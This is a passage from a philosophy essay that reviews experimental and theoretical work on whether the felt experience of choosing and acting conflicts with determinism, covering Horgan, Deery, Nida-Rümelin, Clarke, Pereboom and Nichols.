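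Another objection is that two true-or-false questions are a shallow test. If the follow-up questions also had only two possible answers, someone guessing would have a three-in-four chance of passing each part and a 56% chance of passing both. The explanations between attempts presumably helped, but passing is weak evidence that someone understands what determinism implies.

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* (2023), give reason to take this seriously. In their first experiment, people read about a universe in which everything is completely caused by what happened before it, and in which a man called John decides to have French fries. The researchers removed those who failed a simple check like the ones most earlier studies had used. They then divided the others into three groups and gave each group four statements that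 express one kind of mistake:

- *Bypassing* is the idea that, in a determined universe, what people want and believe has no effect on what they do. Of 97 people, 95 agreed with at least one such statement.
- *Fatalism* is the idea that John will have fries no matter what, even if the past had been different. Of 101 people, 96 agreed with at least one such statement.
- *Intrusion* means bringing indeterminism into the story, for instance by saying that John might have decided differently with everything before his decision exactly the same. Of 92 people, 62 agreed with at least one such statement.

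In a second experiment, people read about a supercomputer that can predict everything, including a bank robbery 45 years in advance. Across both experiments, 475 of 585 people (81%) made at least one of these mistakes. Even counting only people whose average answer to the four statements showed agreement, the total was 409 (70%).

These figures probably overstate the confusion. One of the statements meant to detect bypassing was that it isn't up to John whether to eat fries. An incompatibilist who understands determinism would agree with that, because it is the conclusion of the Consequence Argument. Averaging over four statements reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even so, many people also agreed with statements that no philosopher would accept. Nadelhoffer and colleagues mention a follow-up in which each person saw all three kinds of statement. Nearly half made all three mistakes,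 although the mistakes contradict one another. Samuel Murray, one of the researchers, likewise reported in a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that people tend to answer inconsistently about determinism.

The first experiment is especially relevant to the charity study, because the two describe determinism in almost the same words. The description greatly affects how many people make the bypassing mistake. By the average measure, 91% of the people who read about John's universe made it, but only 43% of those who read about the supercomputer did. However, Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave their participants no training, whereas Deery and colleagues corrected theirs. About a fifth of the people in the 2013 studies got the volcano question wrong at first, and 86% of these answered the follow-up correctly. The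 training therefore seems to have dealt with the crudest form of fatalism, but it included no question about whether people's desires and beliefs still affect what they do if determinism is true.

Misunderstanding could also have pushed the 2013 answers in either direction. Bypassing and fatalism make determinism seem more threatening than it is, so they should lead to more incompatibilist answers, while intrusion should lead to fewer. In the experiment about John, intrusion had a correlation of 0.81 with thinking that people in his universe can have free will, while fatalism had no correlation with it.

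Some of the 2013 data also give a weak reason to doubt that confusion explains the whole result. In the group that imagined choosing between the trees, people whose understanding of determinism had needed correction gave a mean answer of 4.82, against 5.96 for those who had understood at once. In the button study the means were 4.25 and 5.60, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. If lingering fatalism had produced the incompatibilist answers, we would expect the corrected participants to have given the higher ones. However, the corrected groups had only twelve and eight people, and may have included some whose mistake was to understand determinism too weakly.

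People may understand what determinism is and what it implies during a lesson, and still fail to keep it in mind when they answer questions about a particular case. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer call this the tracking problem.

### The two buttons and the wrong kind of ignorance

The button study was meant to test the view that feeling able to choose either option is only a feeling of epistemic openness, or uncertainty. The group that reported not knowing which button paid rated how strongly they agreed that, if causal completeness is true, they had known all along which one did. Most disagreed, with a mean rating of 2.66. The group that felt able to choose either button had a mean of 5.34, so Deery and colleagues conclude that the feeling of being able to choose is more than uncertainty.

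Honma and Inarimori object that participants were asked about the wrong kind of uncertainty. Defenders of the epistemic view think that a person at the buttons feels uncertain about which one she will press, which is different from being uncertain about which one pays. A participant could have decided on H and still had no idea whether it paid.

Replacing one kind of ignorance with the other would not fully fix the test. If researchers asked whether causal completeness would mean that people had known which button they would press, nearly everyone should still say no, because determinism does not let anyone know the future. A better test would separate the feeling of being able to choose from uncertainty about the choice. For example, researchers could ask people who have firmly made up their minds, but have not yet pressed a button, whether they still feel able to choose either one.

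In one useful result, people in the button study saw that ignorance is compatible with determinism. They did not agree with whatever they read about causal completeness, as they might have if the lesson had simply persuaded them that it makes every ordinary belief false.

### Variety, theory and unreliable reports

Even with better questions, researchers might not find a single experience of deliberation, and Honma and Inarimori doubt that there is one. Six parts of the 2013 studies asked about being able to go either way, and 21 of the 263 people who completed them did not agree that they could. People might also feel leeway in some choices and not in others. If experience varies this much, a philosopher cannot claim that everyone feels undetermined, only that some people are more likely to feel one thing than another. This variety could explain the split of 2004 and the disagreement between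 Campbell and Mill, but people could equally be describing the same experience differently. Neither study can separate the two explanations.

They also consider *cognitive penetration*, in which a person's beliefs change the experience itself. A philosopher who believes in undetermined choices may come to feel undetermined. Citing that feeling as evidence for the belief would then be circular, or at best add nothing to the existing support for it. Honma and Inarimori therefore recommend studying people without philosophical training. This is only a partial solution because ordinary people also have theories, which Nahmias and Morris note may come from religion or science. Deery and colleagues themselves suggest that judging one's experience to be incompatible with determinism may gradually make it so.

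Reports may be unreliable even if experience is uniform and unaffected by theory. Anyone can tell coffee from apple juice, but it takes a professional taster to describe a coffee's flavour in detail. Honma and Inarimori suggest that people may similarly know they are deliberating without being able to tell whether they feel leeway in the strong sense or the weak one. People may also mistake what they *believed* while choosing for part of the experience, and report it as such.

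Terence Horgan raises a similar problem. He expects people who reflect on their experience to judge it incompatible with determinism, and he thinks they are wrong. Deery and colleagues answer that people's judgements about their own experience are evidence of what it is like unless there is a positive reason to think they systematically misinterpret it. (Deery has since offered compatibilists another way out, in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*.) The group's default is sensible, but Horgan suggests that people may misinterpret their experience by confusing not feeling determined with feeling undetermined. Someone who confused the two in the sled or button case could give exactly the answers the researchers recorded. The same doubt applies to the 2004 survey, where students had to decide which of two rather abstract sentences matched a memory.

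### What people say while they choose

All of these questions are about leeway, and Honma and Inarimori point out that the experiments leave open whether ordinary people experience themselves as the source of what they do. They call for studies of this. The closest thing to such a study is another pilot by Nahmias, Morris and their colleagues. They gave twelve people descriptions of three apartments and asked them to choose one as if they would be living there the next year, saying aloud whatever they thought and felt. People made comments like "Hardwood floors — I like that" or complained that a place was too far from campus, and then chose the one that attracted them most. Nobody mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice.

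The study provides little evidence because it had only twelve people choose an apartment, and most of them found the choice easy. They may also have felt that they were the source of their choice without mentioning it, just as people describing a room seldom mention that they can see. They had to say their thoughts aloud without explaining them, and a constant background feeling might never become a thought.

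People may start to report such a feeling when researchers encourage them to look for it, as in an experiment from 1927. As Nahmias and Morris recount, the psychologist Honoria Wells trained six observers, including herself, to recognise eight liquids by taste. Over hundreds of trials, they chose one of two liquids to drink and reported everything they had noticed. Early reports were mostly passive. One observer felt that a liquid with the nonsense name Ziv "seemed to draw me". When observers said they were missing something in the choice, they were told to watch for it closely. They were soon reporting "Self-activity" and a "consciousness of action", expressions they knew from the psychological literature.

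Wells compared the observers to beginners at a microscope, who overlook things that are there until they learn to see them. A biologist can check a beginner's report by looking at the same slide, but nobody else could examine what the observers felt. Their training may have helped them notice a feeling everyone has of being the source of their choices, or it may have produced that feeling in them.

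## Raising an arm and the feeling of being the source

A feeling of being the source could easily go unnoticed among the several steps of choosing a liquid or an apartment, so it is easier to look for in a simple movement. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan describes holding up your right hand and closing the fingers into a fist. You would see and feel much the same motion if somebody else lifted your arm and folded your fingers. Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, uses this contrast between raising an arm and having it raised to show that acting feels different from being moved, even when the motion is the same.

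Horgan adds two stranger cases. In one, you wish that your hand would rise and then find it rising as you wanted. In the other, you also notice your wish causing the movement, as you might watch one billiard ball set another rolling. Either would feel alien, because in ordinary action you experience *yourself* as moving the hand. Horgan calls this the experience of "self as source" and thinks it also accompanies things you do without deliberating, such as finding the right key and turning it in the office door. This experience normally comes with a feeling of acting for a purpose and a feeling that you could have refrained.

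These contrasts show that acting and being moved feel different, but not that acting has a feeling of its own. Jesse Prinz, whom Mylopoulos quotes, thinks people can feel controlled but that there is no feeling of being a controller. He could accept all of Horgan's cases, since each includes a strong sense of passivity. Mylopoulos makes the same objection to a later thought experiment of Horgan's, about a woman who behaves normally but feels all her movements as if they were knee-jerk reflexes. When we imagine her, we may only be adding a feeling of passivity, not removing a feeling of agency.

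Some neurological patients feel passive when they make movements that look like actions. Mylopoulos describes Mrs GP, who had anarchic hand syndrome, a result of brain damage. At dinner her left hand put leftover fish bones into her mouth and then grabbed her brother's ice cream, while she begged it to stop embarrassing her. She said the hand had a mind of its own. Bayne mentions another patient whose left hand behaved like this. His right hand also used whatever objects came near, but only the left troubled him, so the two presumably felt different to him. Bayne thinks that such patients lack the usual feeling of doing, whereas Prinz could say that they have an extra feeling of alienation. Mylopoulos replies that it is hard to believe that people who flip omelettes and perform heart surgery can feel a loss of control over such actions but not the control itself. This reply is plausible but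 not conclusive. If Prinz is right, people have no feeling of being the source of their actions, and so no such feeling that determinism could make false.

John Searle's account of acting would also remove the conflict, at least for the bare experience of acting. He identifies that experience with an intention to make something happen. Because an intention does not represent anything as already true, it can fail but cannot be inaccurate. Bayne objects with a case from William James, in which a patient with closed eyes tries to raise an anaesthetised arm, not knowing that something is preventing it from moving. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised that the arm is still down. If he had felt only that he was trying, he would have had no reason to be surprised. So at least part of the experience seems to present him as raising his arm, and that part can be accurate or inaccurate.

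### Agent causation and event causation

When a stone breaks a window, the cause is usually said to be an event, the stone hitting the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory that treats action similarly. On this theory, an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it. If you go to get a beer at a party, your desire for one and your belief about where to find it cause your legs to move. This is *event causation*, a term philosophers often also use for causation by states such as beliefs. In *agent causation*, you yourself cause the movement, and this is not shorthand for something inside you causing it.

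Horgan thinks the language of agent causation fits the feeling, whether or not agent causation exists. The feeling therefore seems to conflict with the standard theory as well as with determinism. If your desire and belief moved your legs, it can seem that *you* didn't move them. Philosophers who defend the causal power of mental states usually believe they are defending agency, so Horgan finds it ironic that the feeling of agency seems to count against their view.

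Whether a person or an event causes an action is a separate question from whether the action was determined. Some libertarians hold that a person's reasons cause an action without making it inevitable, which is event causation without determinism. A person might also be the cause of an action that earlier events determined they would take. So even if people feel that they themselves cause their actions, that feeling doesn't by itself conflict with determinism.

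### Four accounts of feeling like the cause

Timothy O'Connor takes that step. In a 1995 passage that Clarke quotes in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2019), O'Connor says that his reasons do not seem to cause him to act. Instead, he says, "I produce my decision in view of those reasons." He took this to support a theory on which agents cause their free actions and nothing determines them to do so, although the feeling was not his main argument for it. *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* objects that the theory merely stipulates that free acts are undetermined. The appeal to experience has a similar gap, because a person may feel that he produces his decision without feeling that nothing made that decision inevitable.

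In *The phenomenology of agency and deterministic agent causation*, Derk Pereboom (2015) argues that the experience of acting gives no strong support to libertarianism. But he thinks the experience, together with theoretical considerations, does support the view that agents cause their actions. He explores a kind of theory, defended by Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin, on which agent causation is compatible with determinism. On such a theory, when you raise your arm, you as a person are the cause, even if the state of the world long ago ensured that you would be.

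The feeling of being the source seems to include a feeling of settling what happens. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom thinks that people can settle what they do even if factors beyond their control determine it. It can still be true that they would have acted differently if their reasons had been different. The philosopher Helen Steward denies that this is enough for them to settle what they do.

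Pereboom also argues that indeterminism by itself does not let people settle anything. Suppose a woman's moral reasons for raising her hand in a vote exactly balance her selfish reasons for keeping it down. If events are the only causes and make both decisions equally likely, he thinks nothing about her settles which one she makes. Randolph Clarke replies that she settles it by deciding. Pereboom answers that this is not the kind of control he means, because making a decision does not cause it. If he is right, her feeling of being the source could be wrong even if determinism is false.

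Bayne describes a more modest reading. When a barking dog makes a child run away, we see the dog as the cause, but only because it barks. Similarly, people may experience themselves as causes only insofar as they have certain mental states. On this reading, the felt self is where the causes are located, not a further cause. To support the idea that the experience includes mental causes, Bayne imagines a world in which God, or coincidence, keeps people's movements in step with their intentions although neither affects the other. The feeling of acting would be misleading in such a world, which suggests that we normally experience our mental states as helping to cause our movements.

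Bayne does not think this fully captures how the self appears in action. Someone who is trying to stay awake at the wheel or resist a second dessert seems to strive against some of their own mental states. Bayne concludes that people experience themselves as things and not as bundles of states. This does not require anything like a soul, because the thing could be a living human body, and the causes of its actions could still be events in it.

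Clarke asks whether experience is detailed enough to favor any of these theories over the others. We say that water dissolved some sugar, and also that contact with the water made the sugar dissolve. These statements are compatible. One proposal is that an object causes something if and only if some event involving the object causes it. If that is also true of people, then "I raised my arm" and "my intention caused my arm to rise" can both be correct.

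This proposal faces a well-known problem when applied to action. A man may want to drop a glass, and the wish may make him so nervous that the glass slips from his hand. His wish caused the movement, but he did not *act*, and philosophers have not agreed on how to define the sort of causal chain that makes a movement an action. Clarke replies that particular actions could still consist of events even if no definition covers them all. For the experience to conflict with the standard theory, people would have to experience themselves as causes that neither reduce to events nor consist of them. He finds it incredible that people who have never thought of this distinction could feel it.

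Perhaps a few philosophers experience themselves as irreducible causes, just as a forester may see a pine where others see only a tree. In that case their theory has influenced their experience, and if the standard theory is true, they are under an illusion that other people don't share. Clarke allows that people may feel that they cause their actions, but denies that they feel what *kind* of causation it is. This seems right, and it weakens Pereboom's use of the experience as well as O'Connor's. Irreducible agent causation may still exist, but support for it would have to come from arguments about causation or action.

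### Nida-Rümelin's squirrel

Nida-Rümelin (2017), in *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency*, quotes the description of the raised fist, which Horgan first published with John Tienson and George Graham, and thinks it picks out a real feature of experience. But she prefers to say that people experience their behaviour as *active*, because they see the same feature in others. When a squirrel runs up a tree, the squirrel itself seems to contribute to its running. A friend's sudden smile looks like something the friend does. We also experience fidgeting during a talk as active, although we have no conscious intention to fidget, and the same goes for braking suddenly in traffic.

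Since people learn what activity is from these experiences, she defines active behaviour as whatever would make them accurate. Her argument is then roughly:

1. To experience behaviour as active is to experience the person or animal as bringing it about in a way that excludes its being determined by earlier events.
2. Most such experiences are accurate.
3. So earlier events do not determine most of what people and other conscious animals do.
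4. If the smallest physical parts of the world and the laws governing them fixed this behaviour, earlier events would determine it. So they do not fix it.

On her view, determinism at the microphysical level conflicts with unfree action and with a squirrel's running as much as with a carefully considered choice. The alternative, she thinks, is that everyone is under a constant illusion. The squirrel would be a biological robot, and a person who, on a bad drug, saw a friend's smile as a mechanical change in the face would be seeing it correctly.

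She once claimed that people are causes in the special sense that agent-causal theories need, but now thinks that this claim went too far beyond the experience. People feel active for as long as the arm is going up, so she also doesn't think that the agent just sets off the movement and then leaves it to run by itself.

She also rejects the libertarian demand for strong leeway. Her example is Anton, who is sitting on a river beach when a two-year-old boy falls into the water. Anton jumps up and pulls him out. She thinks it is impossible that Anton stays seated, given what he sees, believes and values, although his psychology does not fix how many steps he takes or which of the boy's arms he grabs. She holds that he still acts freely. In her words, it is possible *for* him to act otherwise, because he has the power, but not possible *that* he does. Capes, grabbing his child near traffic, did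 not feel that letting go was a genuine option. Nida-Rümelin can agree that it was out of the question and still say that he felt the power to let go.

Her view is unusual in holding that Anton's psychology can guarantee that he tries to save the boy, even though earlier events cannot determine his movements. She reconciles these claims by distinguishing reasons from causes. The boy's danger motivates Anton, and Anton then brings about the movement in light of it, whereas on the standard theory his recognising the danger would cause the movement. Her whole position depends on this distinction, but people who accept the standard theory will say that being motivated by a reason *is* a way of being caused to act.

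The first premise is the weakest point. Nida-Rümelin adopts it as a working suggestion and leaves its defence for another occasion. Many people would agree that the squirrel looks active, but few would find it obvious that it looks as if nothing in its brain determines its running. They may not see it as determined, which is different from seeing it as undetermined. An example Clarke uses against Horgan also counts against Nida-Rümelin. When a conductor raises the baton and the players raise their instruments, we see the players' movements as actions and also as effects of the conductor's gesture. She could reply that the gesture motivates the players without determining what they do, but it is doubtful that we can see this difference.

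Nida-Rümelin's word "robot" also makes the alternative sound worse than it is, because it suggests something with no inner life. Even if physics fixes every movement the squirrel makes, the squirrel can still be conscious and frightened, and can run because it is frightened. She accepts that her argument is incomplete until somebody shows that established science does not rule out her conclusion.

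### Why Horgan thinks that the feeling is compatible with determinism

A draft paper that Horgan presented in 2005 replies to arguments like Nida-Rümelin's, though it does not discuss her, and it also appeals to animals. A bear can move to get berries from a nearby bush, but it cannot stop a boulder rolling towards it and may be unable to jump a certain crevasse. It helps the bear to feel the difference between what its own movements can change and what they can't, and a feeling of "I can" conveys this difference well. Horgan sees no further benefit in a feeling that is accurate only if the bear is an uncaused cause, especially since people, who are much better at introspection, cannot tell whether their own feeling has that condition. He concludes that it very probably doesn't.

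This explains why animals might have a feeling of agency, and it does not require their actions to be undetermined. It is less convincing as an argument about what the feeling presents. If a feeling with the stricter condition would make the bear behave in the same way, natural selection would not favour either feeling. Horgan must also assume that the conditions for an experience to be accurate are no stricter than its biological function requires.

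Horgan's account of introspection gives compatibilists a more general defence. As Deery and Nahmias explain, he separates *attentive* introspection, which is paying attention to part of one's experience, from *judgmental* introspection, which is forming a judgement about it. A person can attend to an experience of red and then wrongly label it green. Horgan thinks that attention cannot be mistaken in this way, and that judgements about simple experiences seldom are. But some parts of an experience are hard to notice. For instance, most of what we see at any moment is out of focus, and few people realise this until someone points it out.

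When you raise your arm and pay attention to the experience, it seems to you that you are moving your arm, that you are doing it on purpose, and that you could refrain. Paying closer attention won't tell you whether this experience could be accurate if determinism were true, because that question is about how an abstract theory relates to what would have to be true for the experience to be accurate. You have to make a judgement, and Horgan finds that his experience makes neither answer evident. He therefore treats compatibilism as a hypothesis and looks for other evidence to support it.

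Most of that evidence comes from how people use the word "free". They confidently call actions free without checking whether the brain is deterministic, and they do not seem careless in doing so. They also need the idea of freedom for friendship, blame and the law. Horgan argues that it would be strange if a concept with these uses applied only when neurons behave indeterministically, since there is no strong evidence that they do so to any significant degree. We usually call our own actions free because they feel free, so he expects that this feeling, too, can be accurate without indeterminism. An incompatibilist can answer that people seldom check because they take indeterminism for granted.

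Horgan then has to explain why so many people, including himself, are tempted to say that determinism would make the feeling false. The first of his two explanations is that it is hard to experience the same movement as both an action and the effect of a mental state. If a sudden pain makes you wince, you feel the pain cause the movement, and you do not feel that you are *doing* anything. According to Horgan, effects feel inevitable given their causes, while actions feel like things we could have refrained from. People notice that they cannot have both experiences at once and wrongly infer that no movement can be both an action and an effect.

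The second explanation is that the standard for "free" changes with the conversation. If a gunman demands your wallet, you can truly say that you did not hand it over freely. By a lower standard, you can also truly say that you chose to hand it over, since it was possible, though foolish, to refuse. Horgan thinks that asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism raises the standard as high as it can go. An action then counts as free only if nothing determined it and the agent was something like a godlike unmoved mover. Determined actions are not free by that standard, but it is a mistake to think that the same standard applied before anyone asked, or that it applies to the feeling. The feeling does not change with the conversation, and animals that take no part in conversations have it too.

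On Horgan's view, people are the source of what they do only if they at least act because of their reasons. If there is no irreducible agent causation, he thinks this can only mean that their mental states cause their behaviour. The feeling of being the source would then be accurate only if mental states cause behaviour, although the feeling doesn't reveal these causes. The standard theory would therefore describe part of what makes the feeling accurate, even though it seemed to imply that the feeling was false.

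### Testing Horgan's explanation

The shifting standard explains why people who routinely call each other's actions free hesitate as soon as a philosopher mentions determinism. This hesitation would be odd if the feeling were plainly compatible with determinism, as simpler forms of compatibilism hold. The conflicting surveys of students and charity donors fit this pattern, since only the donors had a lesson on determinism first, but the surveys also asked different questions, which may be enough to explain the conflict.

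Researchers could test the explanation more directly by following people after such a lesson. If Horgan is right, these people should soon go back to calling ordinary actions free, without feeling that they have changed their minds. If they had discovered a real conflict, they should either call actions free less readily or admit that they are being inconsistent. The test would be imperfect because people can forget or ignore an uncomfortable conclusion.

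Horgan applies his rule to both sides, so neither Searle nor Mill and Grünbaum can settle the question by looking inward. But almost any question precise enough to separate their views must mention fixed conditions or determinism, which could raise the standard. A libertarian answer would then never count against Horgan. His view could still be true, but the evidence for it would have to come almost entirely from how people use the word "free" and from the biology of bears.

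Horgan also leaves unclear where he draws the line between what attention reveals and what only judgement can add. He counts the feeling that one could refrain as evident, but not the feeling that one could refrain with everything else the same. Searle reports the second feeling as confidently as Horgan reports the first. Horgan doubts Searle's report because, when he introspects, it is evident to him that there is no evident answer to whether his experience includes the second feeling. That is also an introspective report, and Searle need not accept it.

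The most serious problem is in Horgan's first explanation, which says that we cannot feel a movement to be both free and caused because free actions feel avoidable and effects feel inevitable given their causes. If the contents of these two feelings contradict each other, then to feel free is to feel that one's action was *not* inevitable given its causes, which is a libertarian feeling. If they do not contradict each other, they do not explain why we can't have both experiences at once. Horgan could say that the feeling of inevitability is exaggerated and presents effects as unavoidable no matter what we want. The contents would then conflict without making the feeling of freedom libertarian, but it would be strange to feel such inevitability about a movement that seemed to come from one's own wish.

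Clarke doubts that causes usually feel as if they make their effects inevitable. A basketball player can feel that her throw caused the ball to go through the hoop without feeling that it had to go in. He also finds that the two experiences exclude each other less than Horgan thinks. When he cuts a thick branch with long-handled pruning shears, he experiences the branch as coming apart because of *him* and also because of his exertions. Only the exertions themselves are hard to experience in both ways. He suggests that this is because we feel our actions as the person performing them but usually observe causes as spectators, and it is hard to do both at once. On this explanation, Horgan could keep his compatibilism if he gave up the claim that feeling free and feeling caused conflict in what they present.

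## A phone call on a day off and why a determined choice might feel open

Deery and Nahmias ask you to imagine that it is your day off and your phone buzzes. The caller is Liam from work, who has a big meeting with a client. You have worried all morning that he might not be ready, even though you prepared the files for him. The last time he called on your day off, you had to go in. But you have been promising your children for days that you would play soccer with them, and they are waiting outside. You can press green to accept the call or red to decline it.

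You presumably feel that you could press either button and that the choice is up to you. Oisín Deery has proposed two ways for a compatibilist to explain this feeling. On his *simulation account*, from *Why people believe in indeterminist free will* (2015), the feeling is consistent with determinism but seems libertarian because of the way people plan. On his *two-content account*, the feeling may really be libertarian and still be accurate, in one sense, in a determined world.

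### Simulating two afternoons

The simulation account starts from *prospection*, imagining possible futures in order to decide what to do. Martin Seligman, Peter Railton, Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada argued in 2013 that people do this with mental models of the form "in this situation, doing B will lead to outcome O with probability p", and correct them when things turn out differently. Most of this happens unconsciously, but it becomes conscious when the options are hard to compare, such as helping a colleague and keeping a promise to a child. Emotion then provides a common measure. You imagine Liam floundering in front of the client, then the children going back indoors, and notice which feels worse.

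This explains why several futures seem to lie ahead of you, but not why they seem undetermined, since you could imagine several futures while believing that only one was possible. Deery thinks the rest of the explanation is in how people reason about causes.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how some depend on others. To find out whether one variable affects another, you change the first from outside the model, ignoring whatever normally sets it, and see whether the second changes. For example, a barometer's needle falls before it rains, but to learn whether the needle *causes* rain you would have to move it by hand. A variable set from outside the model is called exogenous, and one set by other variables in the model is called endogenous. The philosopher Jenann Ismael argued in 2013 that people treat their own choices as exogenous when they deliberate, setting aside the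 causes of the choice and working out what would follow from each option.

For the phone call, let C be 1 if you answer and 0 if you decline. Let H be 1 if Liam gets your help, and G be 1 if the game goes ahead on time. The model you need while the phone is ringing has two rules:

H = C

G = 1 − C

It has no rule for C, so you can try both values. To restore the causes, let W be the strength of your worry about the meeting and P the strength of your wish to keep your promise. Suppose that the stronger one always wins:

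C = 1 if W is greater than P, and 0 otherwise

If W is 7 and P is 4, you answer.

| | Worry (W) | Promise (P) | Choice (C) | Liam gets help (H) | Game goes ahead (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes cut away, C set to 1 | left out | left out | answer | yes | no |
| Causes cut away, C set to 0 | left out | left out | decline | no | yes |
| Causes restored | 7 | 4 | answer | yes | no |

Cutting away the causes of your choice lets you compare the two options on the day you are actually having. If you kept the causes in, you would decline only if you were less worried or cared more about the promise. So when you imagined declining, you might imagine a day on which Liam was better prepared, and declining would look safer than it is.

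### Why the two models seem to conflict

C can be 1 or 0 in the model where its causes are cut away, but only 1 in the model where they are restored. If someone asks whether your feeling of having two options is consistent with determinism, the question makes you think about both models at once. Deery and colleagues asked this of the people who chose a charity. Deery thinks the models then feel inconsistent, so people judge their experience to be libertarian.

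But the models are consistent. The smaller one has no rule for C, which is different from having a rule that nothing determines C. Both models have the same rules for H and G, so what would happen if you declined is the same in both. Ismael compares them to views of a building from close up and from very far away. The close view leaves out the building's surroundings without implying that it has none.

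The *feeling* may still conflict with determinism. It doesn't if it includes only what the smaller model includes. But John Searle claims that you feel you could decline with your worry, your promise and everything else exactly as they are. If he is right, your feeling conflicts with the larger model, in which C cannot be 0 while W is 7 and P is 4. A libertarian can accept everything Deery and Ismael say about planning and still think Searle is right about the feeling. Deery has explained how people could mistake a compatibilist feeling for a libertarian one. This makes people's reports weaker evidence for libertarian content, but it does not show that the reports are wrong.

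### Ignoring what you know

Deery also tries to explain why a choice seems more open than other things people are unsure about. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that saying a fallen plate "could have broken" means only that, for all we knew before it landed, it would break. Deery thinks this kind of openness, called epistemic openness, is too weak by itself to explain the feeling of choosing.

While you are deciding, however, you ignore much of what you know. You know that your choices have causes, and perhaps that you have never managed to ignore a call from Liam. If you considered this, you might have to admit that you are going to answer. But it doesn't help you compare the two afternoons, so you leave it out. Let K be everything you know and K′ the part you are considering. Any option consistent with K is also consistent with K′, but K′ may allow options that K excludes. So ignoring causes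 can make more options seem open, and never fewer. Deery calls this "rich" epistemic possibility. He thinks it makes options seem so open that they appear undetermined, although their openness still depends only on what you have in mind.

Deery therefore disagrees with Horgan about the source of the mistake. Horgan thinks people misjudge an experience in which nothing suggests indeterminism, but Deery thinks the way the mind produces the experience does suggest it. Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, objects to Horgan that people seem to believe their choices are undetermined before they enter a philosophy class. Deery's account explains this better, because people have been planning for most of their lives by then, whereas a philosopher's question cannot yet have raised their standard for freedom.

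Still, ignoring causes cannot fully explain why a choice feels open. Someone planning a picnic imagines rain and then sunshine without thinking about what would cause either, yet Saturday's weather does not feel undetermined to them. Deery could reply that you can set C by deciding, while the picnicker cannot set the weather. This is fair, but it means that much of the feeling of openness comes from a feeling of control.

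### Nichols on the belief in indeterminism

Shaun Nichols suggests a different origin for the belief that choices are undetermined. In 2012, a year before he, Deery and Matthew Bedke published the charity experiment, he called the experience of choosing "anemic", meaning that it has too little content to be accurate only if choices are undetermined. If he is right, people who believe their choices are undetermined are not simply reporting what they feel.

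Nichols instead traces it to an inference. We find no determining cause when we introspect, so we conclude that there is none. After answering Liam's call, you might remember your worry and your promise, notice that neither forced you to answer, and conclude that nothing did. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Bound*, his book on free will, Nichols thinks the problem of free will arises because this conclusion conflicts with a compulsion to look for a cause of every event. He considers the inference unjustified, so "our intuition of indeterminism counts for nothing". The review points out that this would not trouble a libertarian who had other grounds for their view, and that it does not settle whether choices are undetermined.

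This inference needs explaining because people don't make it everywhere. Nichols observes that people can't feel what causes a headache either, yet nobody concludes that headaches are undetermined. Deery uses this observation against Horgan, who must explain why people would confuse not feeling determined with feeling undetermined when they make a choice but not when they have a headache. Nichols answers that people overestimate their access to the causes of their choices in particular. In support, he cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency of people to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

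Kissel doubts that this helps. The illusion occurs with things like locks and bicycles, which people take to be deterministic mechanisms. Nichols would then be saying that people think of choices as determined mechanisms and therefore conclude that choices are not determined.

Kissel suggests instead that the belief comes from how people think about their reasons. People often find that their reasons do not require any particular option, like Schopenhauer's man choosing between the club and the theatre. Since they also think of reasons as causes, they may infer from "my reasons did not make me choose this" that "nothing made me choose this". Kissel admits that this inference confuses two meanings of "make", and that none of the versions he tries is fully convincing. But his idea does predict that people should be less inclined to call a choice undetermined when they don't think the person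 deliberated, as with an alcoholic who reaches for a beer.

Nichols and Deery could both be right, because they may be explaining different things. Deery objects that Horgan looks back to the causes of a decision, while people who are deciding look ahead to their options. The same objection applies to Nichols. While the phone is ringing, you are not looking for what will make you answer. Nichols's explanation fits what people believe when they think about choices they have made, and Deery's fits what they feel before they choose.

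### Chalmers's Eden

The two-content account is for compatibilists who find these explanations unconvincing. *The Fall From Eden* (Deery, 2015) bases it on a theory of colour that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2006.

When you see a red apple, its redness seems to be a simple quality spread over the surface. It doesn't look like an arrangement of particles or a tendency to cause experiences in people. But we have good reason to think that no object has such a quality. If seeing red is accurate only when the object has that quality, then every experience of colour is false, and seeing a real apple as red is no more accurate than hallucinating a red one.

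Chalmers avoids this conclusion by arguing that the experience has two contents. Its *perfect content* is that the apple has the simple quality. This would be true only in a world he calls Eden, where things really are coloured the way they look. Its *imperfect content* is that the apple has whatever property normally causes people to see red. Some physical property of the apple's skin does this, so the imperfect content is true. The perfect content determines the imperfect one by setting an ideal. In Eden, simple redness would make things look red. Nothing in our world matches that ideal perfectly, but the physical property comes close enough.

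Deery applies each step to choice. He calls a world in which libertarianism is true an "Agentive Eden". The perfect content of your experience is that you could press either button with everything else the same, which is false if determinism is true. The imperfect content can be true in a determined world. It is that you have whatever people normally have when they feel free to choose, such as an ability to weigh the options and act on the result.

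Deery's other paper describes a case that would trouble compatibilists if the experience had only the perfect content. You wake at night and feel free to switch on the light or lie still. On another night you feel exactly the same, but a drug has paralysed you without your knowledge. If determinism is true and the feeling is only libertarian, it is equally false on both nights. Yet on the first night it seems to be right about something. The imperfect content accounts for the difference, because on the second night you lack an ability that normally goes with the feeling.

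Deery also suggests how a libertarian experience might arise in a determined world. Background beliefs may shape this experience, much as growing up among right-angled buildings may make people more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Measuring the lines doesn't remove the illusion, and becoming a compatibilist likewise might not change how it feels to choose. Deery says there is no definitive evidence that beliefs shape the experience this way.

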